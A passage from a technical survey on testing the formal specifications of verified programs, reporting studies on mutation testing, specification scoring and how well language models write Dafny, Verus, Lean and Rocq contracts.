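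The 35.6% figure is an estimate because the scores come from only five correct input-output pairs per task and the wrong outputs derived from them. Using twelve pairs instead of five changed the results by about two percentage points on average. Two PhD students also rated 100 of the contracts, and the tool's overall verdict on the postcondition agreed with their judgment of the whole contract for 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs.

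### Returning the scores to the model

If a contract's scores show which condition is wrong and in which direction, a model can use them to revise the contract. Misu and colleagues built an agent, VeriAct, that does this. It writes a contract, runs OpenJML, gets the four scores from Spec-Harness and tries again, with at most ten tool calls per task. They gave the same tools to two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents received scores from one set of cases, and the final evaluation used another set that they never saw.

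The table compares each agent with and without access to Spec-Harness, on 120 tasks from each benchmark. A contract is "good" if it verifies and reaches the three-quarters threshold on both postcondition scores.

| Benchmark and agent | Verified, without | Verified, with | Good, without | Good, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench: Claude Code | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| SpecGenBench: Codex | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
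| SpecGenBench: VeriAct | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| FormalBench: Claude Code | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| FormalBench: Codex | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| FormalBench: VeriAct | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

Every agent wrote more good contracts with the scores. The gain was statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench, but the other three gains could be due to chance. VeriAct, which was designed for this task, had no advantage over Codex, a general agent running the same model (GPT-6.1 Sol).

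In five of the six comparisons, the feedback lowered the share of contracts that verified, which is the usual measure of performance. An agent told that its postcondition is too weak will strengthen it, and the stronger version is harder to prove. In 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the Spec-Harness target but that OpenJML couldn't verify against the code.

### Programs that should fail

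All the tests so far give the verifier a chosen input, but a tester can instead give it a faulty program and no input. The tester makes a small change to a verified program, producing a "mutant", then leaves the contract alone and runs the verifier again. A good contract should make the proof fail, which is called killing the mutant. If the mutant still verifies, it has survived, and the contract may be too weak.

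Suppose the array program copies the elements after position k with the statement result[i] := s[i + 1], and a mutant changes this to result[i] := s[i]. The mutant keeps the element at k and drops the last one. The verifier rejects the mutant under the full contract but accepts it if the contract lacks the clause for elements from k on.

A surviving mutant doesn't always mean a weak contract, because some changes don't affect the program's results. A loop that starts at i = 0 and adds 1 on each pass stops at the same point whether its condition is i < size(s) − 1 or i ≠ size(s) − 1. Testers call the changed program an equivalent mutant. No contract should kill it, since it computes the right answer on every valid input.

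In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in Dafny. Their tool can make 40 kinds of change to a program. They adapted 30 from mutation tools for other languages and derived the other 10 by finding bug fixes in the commit history of public Dafny projects and reversing them. Typical changes replace a variable with another of the same type, swap two neighboring statements or turn < into <=.

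From 794 programs, MutDafny made 118,458 mutants:

| Result | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Killed: the proof failed | 76,517 | 64.6% |
| Survived: the proof succeeded | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Not a valid program | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Timed out | 486 | 0.4% |

The surviving mutants included 11,035 in methods with a postcondition, which was too many to read. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and examined the 284 surviving mutants in them, which took one person eight hours. They found that 157 were equivalent to the original program, 50 were unclear, and the remaining 77 traced back to five weak specifications.

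All five specifications limit what the output may contain but fail to require everything that should be there. One, for inserting a value into a binary search tree, requires the result to be a valid tree but doesn't require it to contain the new value, so a program that returns the tree unchanged passes. Another, for the sum of the common divisors of two numbers, requires only that no common divisor exceed the sum, so a program could leave some divisors out. The other three concern the elements that two arrays share, or that only the first contains, and all three accept an empty list. One of these is the shared-elements contract that Lahiri had already criticized. Language models had written four of the five programs.

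IronSpec changes the specification instead of the code. It makes the postcondition slightly stronger and checks whether the original code still verifies. If it does, the code does more than the specification requires, and the specification could perhaps be stronger. A person has to decide whether it should be. For example, a left-to-right search always finds the first occurrence, so this method would suggest requiring the first occurrence even where the contract correctly allows any.

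### What a killed mutant shows

Killed mutants can also mislead, because a mutant keeps the original program's loop invariants and hints, which may no longer fit the changed code. The proof can then fail even though the program still gives the right answers. Pinto, Faria and colleagues (*DSpec2Test*, 2026) ran generated tests on 170 MutDafny mutants that had failed verification. They examined by hand the mutants that passed every test and found 17 that behaved exactly like the original.

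An invariant can also kill a mutant that the contract would have accepted. If the array program's loop has the invariant that all elements copied so far are correct, the mutant with result[i] := s[i] breaks it. The proof then fails even if the postcondition lacks its third clause, so the weak contract appears to have caught a fault.

Misu and colleagues found signs that this happens often. For 55 Java contracts, they examined an existing score based on mutated code. Of the mutants it counted as detected, only 27% had failed because the postcondition rejected them, while 32% had timed out and 40% had other proof failures inside the mutated code. Even so, the score agreed more closely than Spec-Harness did with human ratings of how much the same contracts cover. It seems reasonable for ranking contracts but poor for identifying which clause needs work.

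### Separating weak contracts from equivalent mutants

Running the programs can show that a surviving mutant isn't equivalent. If a mutant and the original both verify but return different outputs for some valid input, the contract accepts both outputs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such inputs. Its tool generates up to 200 inputs that satisfy the precondition, runs the original program and each surviving mutant on them, and compares the outputs.

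One of their examples is a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is larger than a given distance. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 verifies. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. Anyone can check this by verifying both programs and running them on that input.

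Before looking for mutants, DafnyCert tries to prove that there is nothing to find. It calls the method twice on the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the two results are equal:

```
method CheckRemove(s: seq<int>, k: nat)
  requires k < |s|
{
  var a := Remove(s, k);
  var b := Remove(s, k);
  assert a == b;
}
```

Dafny can use only the contract of Remove, so the proof succeeds only if the postcondition allows at most one output. If Dafny could also use the code inside Remove, the proof would be trivial. Unlike an assertion about [1,2,3,4,5], the proof covers every valid input and doesn't require anyone to supply a correct answer. The solver may still need help. For a similar method on sequences, Dafny didn't conclude by itself that two sequences with equal elements are equal, so the proof needed a few extra lines.

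Silva and colleagues applied both methods to 3,910 Dafny programs from two benchmarks, and the tool settled 91.3% of them without help. The results often contradicted the benchmarks' labels. In the smaller benchmark, people had graded 218 contracts. The results contradicted 20 of their labels, and in 19 of those cases the graders had called a contract strong although it allowed several outputs. In the larger benchmark, a language model had written contracts meant to be strong or weak. Among the files with a single method, 70.2% of the contracts meant to be strong allowed several outputs.

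Silva and colleagues call a contract "weak" if it allows more than one output for some valid input, which is narrower than the word's meaning elsewhere. The correct contract for finding any position of a number is weak in this sense. A contract that allows only one output can still be wrong. For example, the model that counted array positions from one wrote a postcondition that requires the output [1,3,4,5] for the input [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2. The two calls would give equal results, and only a test with the correct answer, [1,2,4,5], would reveal the mistake.

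### Code the proof never used

Mutation is slow because each mutant needs its own proof. MutDafny took 22 minutes per program on average. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gets related information from a single proof. Like ProofPulse, it uses the solver's report of what was enough to complete the proof. In this case, the report is a set of labels for statements and parts of the contract.

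If the proof doesn't use a statement, the program would still be provable with almost any replacement for that statement. One unused statement therefore indicates many surviving mutants.

Tomb and Joshi illustrate this with a binary search that has a precondition, "the array is sorted", but no postcondition. Dafny still has to prove that the program never reads outside the array. That proof uses the line that calculates the midpoint but not the lines that return the answer, so those lines could return any value. It doesn't use the precondition either, and Dafny warns that the precondition is unnecessary. Deleting it would be the wrong repair if the program is supposed to find a given number, because proving a postcondition that −1 means the number is absent would require the array to be sorted.

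The method also catches assertions that pass because a contract contradicts itself. In another example, a search function without any code has a contract that requires the returned index to be strictly between two given positions. A test calls it on [42,43] with the positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so Dafny can prove anything about the result, including that the element at that index is 45. With coverage turned on, Dafny reports that it proved the assertion from contradictory assumptions.

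Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four Dafny projects, including Amazon's encryption library and Dafny's own standard library. It produced 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for assumptions or assertions that the proofs didn't need, which clutter a program but don't make its contract wrong. The most serious finding was an inconsistency in the background facts that Dafny adds to every proof, which its developers have since fixed. On one project, smoke testing gave 2,897 warnings and the coverage analysis gave 78.

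The analysis added 20% to 73% to the total verification time, mostly because of a few very hard proofs. The typical proof took about as long as before. The analysis also made some proofs less stable. When Tomb and Joshi repeated the verification with random changes that shouldn't affect the result, the analysis increased failures from 18 to 85 in one project and from 13 to 42 in another.

Coverage misses a weak contract if the proof uses every statement. Suppose the array program is the single line result := s[..k] + s[k+1..], which joins the elements before k to those after it. If the third clause is missing, the proof still needs this line to establish the length and the first k elements, so no warning appears.

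A faulty program can expose the error. Changing the second part to s[k..size(s) − 1] makes the program remove the last element instead of the one at k, but the result still satisfies the two remaining clauses. A tool that makes one small edit at a time might never produce this mutant, because both ends of the slice have to change, and changing either end alone gives the wrong length. The assertion that [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2 gives [1,2,4,5] fails on the same contract, regardless of the code.

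## Running verified code on tests

The most familiar kind of test doesn't use the contract. The tester runs the program on [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 2 and checks that it returns [1,2,4,5]. Such a test can catch errors even after a verifier has proved that the program meets the contract for every valid input, because the expected answer comes from an independent source. If the postcondition lacks its clause for elements from index k on, a program that returns [1,2,0,0] can pass the verifier, but a single run shows that it is wrong.

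A run also exercises parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as the compiler, the libraries and the code that passes data in and out of the program. A failed test therefore has many possible causes.

### Locating the fault

After a positive test, the tester knows whether the proof passed and whether the program's output is correct. With little extra work, the tester can also check whether that output satisfies the model's postcondition, even if the output is wrong. Together, these three results narrow down the fault. The table assumes that the input is valid and that the test's expected answer is right.

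| Proof | Program's output | Postcondition, on that output | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Correct | Accepts | None visible on this input |
| Passes | Wrong | Accepts | Postcondition too weak |
| Passes | Wrong | Rejects | Precondition too strong, or the program that ran is not the program in the proof |
| Passes | Correct | Rejects | Postcondition too strong, and the precondition excludes this input or the program that ran is not the program in the proof |
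| Fails | Correct | Accepts | Proof hints too weak, precondition too weak, or a fault that appears only on other inputs |
| Fails | Correct | Rejects | Postcondition too strong |
| Fails | Wrong | Accepts | Program wrong and postcondition too weak |
| Fails | Wrong | Rejects | Program wrong |

The program that returns [1,2,0,0] belongs in the second row, because the postcondition accepts its wrong output.

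A program can pass the proof and still return output that the postcondition rejects, because the proof covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition. Suppose a program should remove the element at index k from an array s, but returns the array unchanged when k is the last index. If the precondition is k < size(s) − 1, the proof succeeds because it doesn't cover that case. A test with s = [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 4 then returns the same array, which the postcondition's length clause rejects. The tester can evaluate the precondition on the test input to confirm that it excludes that input. If the input satisfies the precondition, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in the compiler.

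A postcondition can also reject a correct output after a successful proof. For example, a model might add a postcondition that s[k] must not occur in the result, find that the proof fails, and make it succeed by adding a precondition that all elements of s are different. On [1,3,3] with k = 1, the program correctly returns [1,3]. The postcondition rejects this output because it contains 3, and the precondition rejects the input because 3 occurs twice, so both conditions are too strong.

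If the program crashes or times out, there is no output to evaluate. A timeout doesn't necessarily mean that the contract is wrong, because Dafny proves that a program eventually stops but not how soon.

We learn little about the contract from a correct output, because even a correct program with no postcondition falls in the first row on every test. Running the code can expose a weak postcondition only if the program makes a mistake that the postcondition allows.

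### Faults outside the contract

A wrong test can make a postcondition look too weak. If somebody mistakenly recorded the expected answer for k = 2 as [1,2,3,5], the correct program would fail the test while its output satisfied the postcondition, and a tester using the table would blame the postcondition. The tester should therefore check the expected answer before strengthening the postcondition.

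*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes how Donaldson's group wrote a formal model of the control-flow rules of SPIR-V, a language for programs that run on graphics processors. The group compared the model with the official specification, several test suites, an existing validator and the judgment of experts. Every disagreement revealed a mistake in the model or in at least one of these sources, and the group corrected the official specification, the tests and the validator as a result.

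Translation is another possible cause. Dafny translates a verified program into a language such as C# or Rust, and that language's tools then compile it into an executable. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) notes that users have to trust both steps to preserve the program's meaning, although testers have found a number of bugs in Dafny's compiler. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan report in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) that Dafny's verifier has had soundness bugs too. They built a compiler for part of the Dafny language and proved that it preserves what the verifier established. Donaldson calls bugs in a verifying compiler "particularly insidious" because neither code review nor verification will catch them, but isn't fully convinced that bugs in verification tools do much harm in practice.

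Lean programs also depend on unverified code. Leo de Moura's remark that users have to trust only the kernel applies to checking proofs. To run a program, they also have to trust Lean's runtime, which manages memory and reads files. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. The blogger removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude fuzz it. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte file with an enormous stated data size made the runtime reserve about 23 bytes and then try to read far more into them. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time. A similar file crashed lean-zip's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything.

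The same pattern appeared before language models wrote proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that run across several servers. They found 16:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
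| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

In one case, the connecting code assumed that a single network read would always return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Two of the bugs in the tools could make them accept incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing kit that tests these boundaries rather than the verified code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

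Small programs need connecting code too. Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempt HumanEval's 164 Python problems by writing Dafny and compiling it to Python. Dafny accepted a program for 144 of the problems, and 127 of those programs passed all the tests. Only about half of the other 17 used a wrong algorithm. Many of the rest failed because the problem description was ambiguous or because Dafny's types didn't match Python's. For example, a Python list can mix numbers, text and empty values, but a Dafny list can hold only one type, so the program has to wrap each element in a custom type. After compilation, the wrapped elements don't equal the plain Python values in the test, even if their contents are right.

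### Why invalid inputs say little about code

The contract doesn't specify what the program should do on an invalid input, such as [1,2,3,4,5] with k = 5, so neither a crash nor an output on that input shows whether the program is correct [99]. When Wang and colleagues test preconditions on such inputs, they record crashes separately from the precondition's result, because a crash comes from the program and not the contract.

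Invalid inputs can make a comparison between programs meaningless. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a system that writes tests, asks the user which ones are right, and discards programs that fail the approved tests. In one example, the system's top-ranked test for a function on an array of numbers used an empty array and expected 0. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. The reference program also crashed, because it divides by the length of the array. The problem implicitly required a non-empty array, so the test gave no reason to prefer any of the 80 programs.

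To avoid such cases, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) adds preconditions to existing coding problems and uses them to filter out invalid inputs. Without a trusted precondition, a tester has to guess which inputs are valid. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats every input that crashes the program as invalid. This may discard inputs that reveal a bug, but it isn't easy to tell whether the program or the input is at fault.

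Behavior on invalid inputs can matter if unverified code calls the program, because the caller may violate the precondition. The contract should then be changed to cover those inputs. If the user wants an error message for k = 5, the precondition should allow any k and the postcondition should require the message when k is out of range. A positive test can then check k = 5, since it is now a valid input with a correct output.

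### Clover's cross-checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to combine proofs with running the code. It takes a program, a contract and an English description, and checks whether each agrees with the other two. For most of the checks, Clover gives GPT-4 only one of the three, has it reconstruct another, and compares the result with the original.

GPT-4 writes a new program from the contract alone, with the function's name removed. Clover then runs the new program and the original on five inputs. If the contract lacks the clause for elements from k on, GPT-4 has no instructions for those positions. The two programs may then return different outputs, which would show that the contract is too weak.

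To evaluate Clover, Sun and colleagues wrote 60 small Dafny programs and made four faulty versions of each. Dafny accepted all 240 faulty versions because the code in each one still satisfied the contract. Clover rejected all 240 and accepted 45 of the 60 correct originals when it ran each check once. It accepted 52 of the originals when it ran each check up to ten times and counted any success as a pass.

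The table shows how many faulty versions each check rejected with ten tries. Sun and colleagues weakened only the contract in one group of 60, and weakened both the contract and the description in the same way in the other.

| Check | How Clover compares | Weak contract | Weak contract and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code satisfies contract | Dafny proof | 0 | 0 |
| Contract to new code | Five runs | 16 | 21 |
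| Description to new contract | Dafny proof of equivalence | 60 | 30 |
| Contract to new description | GPT-4's judgment | 13 | 4 |
| Code to new description | GPT-4's judgment | 0 | 43 |
| Description to new code | Five runs | 4 | 18 |

Writing new code from the contract caught only 16 of the 60 weak contracts, probably because GPT-4 could often generate the intended program even from an incomplete contract and had ten tries to do so. The equivalence proof caught all 60, but it depended on the description being correct. When the description was weak too, the code was the only evidence of what the user wanted, and comparing the code with the description became the most useful check.

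Clover also found mistakes in programs that people had written. In an existing set of 50 Dafny programs, 33 were suitable for the method, and Clover rejected nine of them. Six of those nine were faulty, five because their preconditions contradicted their descriptions and one because its postcondition was too weak.

The method needs a description and a contract that allow exactly one output for each input, so it can't handle a task such as finding any position of a number. It also checks only whether the program, the contract and the description agree, so every check can pass if all three share the same mistake.

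Li and colleagues used a similar consistency check to keep the user involved. Their system writes a Dafny specification but shows the user only an English summary of it. In a demonstration, the user asked for a number sequence and deliberately typed n − 4 instead of n − 3 in the rule. The rule then made no sense for the third term after the start. The model invented a value for that term, which made the specification acceptable to Dafny. The invented value appeared in the summary, so the user could see the problem and correct the request.

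### Verified programs that fail their tests

The published method that Vempaty and colleagues reran with Claude Opus 4.7 is the one from Li and colleagues. As well as HumanEval, they used two larger sets of Python problems, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench v6, and generated ten programs per problem:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
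| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| All attempted programs that passed the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

Most of the HumanEval programs were correct, but the proofs did little to ensure this because few of them involved a postcondition. The success rate on the tests was 37 percentage points lower on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, while Dafny's acceptance rate was only 7 points lower. A user who looked only at the "verified" label would therefore have had almost no warning of the lower success rate.

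The fourth row uses the purely syntactic search that missed the faulty version of MaxCorrect. This search can also reject a good postcondition if it is written out in full next to the code instead of naming a formula or function from the specification file. Li and colleagues did not design their method to produce such references, so the 1.9% partly reflects a difference in conventions. The 5.3% is stronger evidence because it counts postconditions with or without such references.

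HumanEval programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one (80.2% against 94.2%), and the pattern was the same on the other two benchmarks. Only 86 HumanEval programs had a postcondition, and the model may have written them mainly for harder problems, so these results don't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

Vempaty and colleagues then examined their own system, VCG. One agent splits a problem into components, and others write a specification, code and proof for each. Dafny has to accept the proof, the code has to pass any examples in the problem description, and the postcondition has to refer to the specification. Most of the other programs lacked this reference. According to *VCG*, Emergence AI's own account of the system, the company added the reference check because about 27% of the Dafny-accepted components in an internal audit failed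 it. Vempaty and colleagues caution that confirming this estimate would require the original records.

For problems in Rust, VCG counts a program as fully verified only if every component meets these requirements. On a Rust version of the MBPP exercises, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

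These 353 failures show that the programs didn't do what the tests required, but not why. A weak postcondition is one explanation. Vempaty and colleagues list others, including errors in how the components fit together, a fault in Dafny's translation to Rust, a wrapper that passes data incorrectly, a wrong test, and running out of time or memory. They don't estimate how common each cause is. Evaluating each postcondition on the wrong output would separate many of these cases, as in the diagnostic table.

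Emergence AI gives a rough breakdown for VCG's Python programs on LiveCodeBench v6, including components that it couldn't verify. About a third of all attempts failed:

| Result | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Wrong output | 3% |
| Error while running | 12% |
| Timeout | 10% |
| Failure of the test system, or no program to test | 8% |

The company nevertheless describes misread requirements as the main problem. The breakdown neither confirms nor rules this out, because a misread requirement can also cause a crash or a slow program. But it does show that failed tests often don't involve a wrong answer, let alone one that a postcondition allowed.

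On VeriContest, 1,316 of the fully verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues checked these programs' contracts by comparing each precondition with the reference and running each postcondition with Post2Exe, and 535 of the contracts (41%) passed both checks. The other 781 programs had accepted proofs and correct outputs, so running them gave no sign that their contracts had failed a check.

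Some of the 781 contracts may be right, since the comparison of preconditions relies on a proof, which can fail for reasons other than a wrong contract. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a contract by how well its program performs. A weak contract does no immediate harm if the program is correct, but a later change could break the program without making the proof fail.

### Proving a translated benchmark

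In VeriContest's proof task, a model receives the expert specification and a correct program and must write the proof. GPT-5.5 did best in the original evaluation, solving 13.95% of the problems on the first attempt. Five months after the benchmark came out, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported Lean proofs for all of its problems in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. The version they used had 1,007 problems, one more than the current version, and produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs in about 35 hours for $1,792. It was allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, but no theorem needed more than seven.

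The programs are in Rust and their specifications in Verus, but the proofs are about Lean versions of both. Rust-Prover, the system behind the result, works in four steps:

1. A translation tool or an agent rewrites the Verus specification as ordinary Rust code.
2. Other tools translate this code and the program into Lean.
3. Rust-Prover forms a theorem. For the array task, it would be that for any s and k with k < size(s), running the program and then checking the three clauses never produces an error.
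4. An agent writes the proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

The agents could not change the program or the theorem, and the system rejected any proof that used "sorry" or extra assumptions. But these safeguards apply only to the Lean version. If the translation dropped the clause about elements from k onward, the kernel would accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran the rewritten specifications on VeriContest's test suites. Of the 1,007 specifications, 658 passed, meaning they accepted every correct case and rejected every wrong output. These tests can expose a lost clause or a precondition that has become too strong. The suites have no invalid inputs, so they can't expose a precondition that has become too weak, but that error would only have made the theorem harder to prove.

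The suites couldn't settle the other 349 specifications, which went to review:

| Why the suite gave no result | Specifications | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The suite could not finish | 169 | An agent compared each with the Verus original, and 23 had a second review |
| A "for every" or "there exists" that the evaluator can't enumerate | 134 | Sample of 20 |
| The problem has no suite | 44 | Sample of 20 |
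| Several answers are correct | 2 | Check of every answer that the specification accepted |

The sampled reviews found no mistakes, but 138 specifications had neither a completed suite nor an individual review. These include the specifications with the most complicated logic for an evaluator, where a translation error could be harder to spot.

The translated programs needed a separate test, so Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Lean programs on 19,555 cases from the suites. Every output matched the Rust program's. The cases came from only 105 problems, about a tenth of the benchmark. The researchers tried nine others but couldn't run them, because they took too long or had inputs the test system didn't support.

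For 27 problems, the researchers also had to change the program or specification before the tools could translate it. In 17 of these, they replaced text with lists of bytes, and in another, a floating-point square root with an integer one. They checked the changes with reviews and, for most of the problems, by running the old and new versions on the same inputs.

Proving the code in Verus avoids translating it into Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 49 of them within ten attempts each. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them during training. Verus also relies on a solver's result, whereas anyone with the Lean files can recheck the proofs.

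## What the tests have found in specifications written by language models

Claude Opus 5.5 could prove almost any VeriContest program correct once experts had written the specification. Writing the specification is a separate skill, and several groups have measured it by checking model-written specifications against positive and negative tests. The models they tested were all released by spring 2026, and newer ones probably do better, as they already do at proofs.

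The VERINA results from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. In a later version of their paper, Ye and colleagues report that the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code in one attempt for 72.6% of the 189 problems, and a specification that was neither too strong nor too weak for 52.3%. The tests found few specifications plainly wrong. As with o4-mini's postconditions, far more either didn't compile or got an unknown verdict.

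### The effect of negative tests

In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tested six models on the 581 contest problems in Verus-SpecGym. Each model worked as an agent that could read the Verus documentation, edit files and try its draft on three sample cases. It could use up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every case, including those in a larger hidden set.

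The table shows how many specifications accepted every valid input and correct output, and how many also rejected every invalid input and wrong output:

| Model | Passed the positive cases | Passed all cases | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 3.6 |
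| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 3.3 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is about 6 points behind Gemini on positive cases alone and 20 points behind when negative cases are included. The gap widens because 109 GPT-5.3-Codex specifications accepted every positive case but also at least one negative case. The sample cases may have contributed to this, because all three were positive. An agent that tried its draft on them could find out that the draft was too strong, but not that it was too weak.

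The limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes also affects the ranking, because models differ in price and speed and so do different amounts of work within it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the way a provider charges for repeated text can change how much work the budget covers.

Models wrote more wrong specifications for harder problems, but they also got some easy ones wrong. Gemini passed 90% of the problems in the easiest group and 50% in the hardest, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 73% and 27%. The hardest group contained only a few problems.

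A model's results also varied from one attempt to the next. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole benchmark. Its score stayed between 55.9% and 57.8%, but it passed different problems each time. It passed 439 problems at least once and only 202 all three times. Somebody with a good test suite could therefore ask for several specifications and keep one that passes, but would have no easy way to choose among them without the suite.

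### Correct code and a wrong contract

A model that misunderstands a problem should get both the code and the specification wrong. To find out how often this happened, Agarwal and colleagues looked at the 245 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a failing specification. For 187 of them, each input had a single correct output and the researchers had a Python program from the same model. The program was correct for 153 of these.

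Some of those 153 specifications may have failed only because the model made a mistake in Verus, since 54 of the 245 didn't compile. But even if all 54 were among the 153, the model would still have solved 99 problems in Python while writing specifications for them that compiled but failed a test.

The gap between code and specifications is even larger in VeriContest. Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each of the 1,006 problems. The prompt included one worked example, and the models could not run Verus. A precondition passed only if it was equivalent to the experts' version, and a postcondition passed only if it accepted every positive test and rejected every negative one. In the current version of the paper, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.16%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on both, with 95.43% and 27.24%.

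Many of the failures were again errors in the specification language. Xie and colleagues report what share of each model's failures these were, which makes it possible to estimate how often a specification was right once it compiled:

| Model | Correct code | Correct specification | Failed specifications with syntax or compile errors | Correct among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 72.3% | About 83% |
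| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 48.5% | About 42% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 7.9% | 55.0% | About 16% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 4 of about 6 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote similar numbers of specifications that didn't compile, roughly 310 and 355, so most of the difference between their scores comes from specifications that compiled but had the wrong meaning. Among these, GPT-5.5 got the precondition wrong about three times as often as the postcondition, while Claude Opus 4.7 got the postcondition wrong about twice as often as the precondition.

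The precondition check is strict. LeetCode 34, the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number, limits the array to 100,000 elements, each between −1 billion and 1 billion. A precondition that omits any of these limits is too weak, even if the model has otherwise described the task correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8% of the problems in Verus-SpecGym but only 22.6% in VeriContest. The problems and the pass rules differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because the model could see and correct compile errors in Verus-SpecGym.

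Xie and colleagues suspect that models have seen far fewer specifications than programs in training. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5's score for writing code fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when they gave it the experts' specification instead of the English description. A common mistake was to copy number types that exist only in Verus specifications into code that had to run.

### HumanEval+ and its ten negative cases

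*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (August 2026) reports a study in which negative tests made no difference. The researchers gave six models the English descriptions and Python programs for HumanEval's 164 problems and asked for specifications in Rocq. The positive tests, about 756 per problem on average, came from HumanEval+, an extended version of the benchmark. The researchers made 10 negative tests per problem by running mutants of the Python programs.

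Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each positive case, with up to three attempts per proof. If it could also prove that the specification accepted a negative case, the specification failed. The table gives the number of problems, out of 164, that reached each stage:

| Author of the specification | First positive case proved | All positive cases proved | Also passed the negative cases |
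|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| Human experts | 124 | 50 | 50 |

The best model therefore scored 28.05%, but the experts' own specifications scored only 30.49%, probably because the prover failed on many correct ones.

The large number of positive cases makes this problem worse, because a specification fails if even one proof fails. If each proof had an independent 99.9% chance of success, a perfect specification would pass 756 positive cases less than half the time. In practice, the proofs for one specification are similar, so they tend to succeed or fail together, but the score still depends heavily on the prover.

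The negative tests removed no specification that had passed the positive ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the programs are simple and because a loose specification is unlikely to pass hundreds of varied positive cases. The second reason is doubtful. A postcondition that is always true accepts every correct output, and this is trivial to prove, so no number of positive cases can remove it.

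The models also had the Python program, unlike in Verus-SpecGym, and a specification that closely follows a correct program is unlikely to be too weak. The negative check was also lenient. The prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output, so a weak specification would pass if the prover mistakenly judged that it rejected that output.

The study gives better evidence about why specifications don't compile. Of the 156 invalid Rocq specifications written by the three strongest models, 45% mixed up types, for example by using a natural number where Rocq expected an integer. Another 22% used a library without importing it. In 17%, the model defined a recursive function that Rocq rejected because its check couldn't establish from the definition that the recursion would end. One such function made sense mathematically and computed a sequence in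 which each term is the sum of the previous four.

### Methods from real projects

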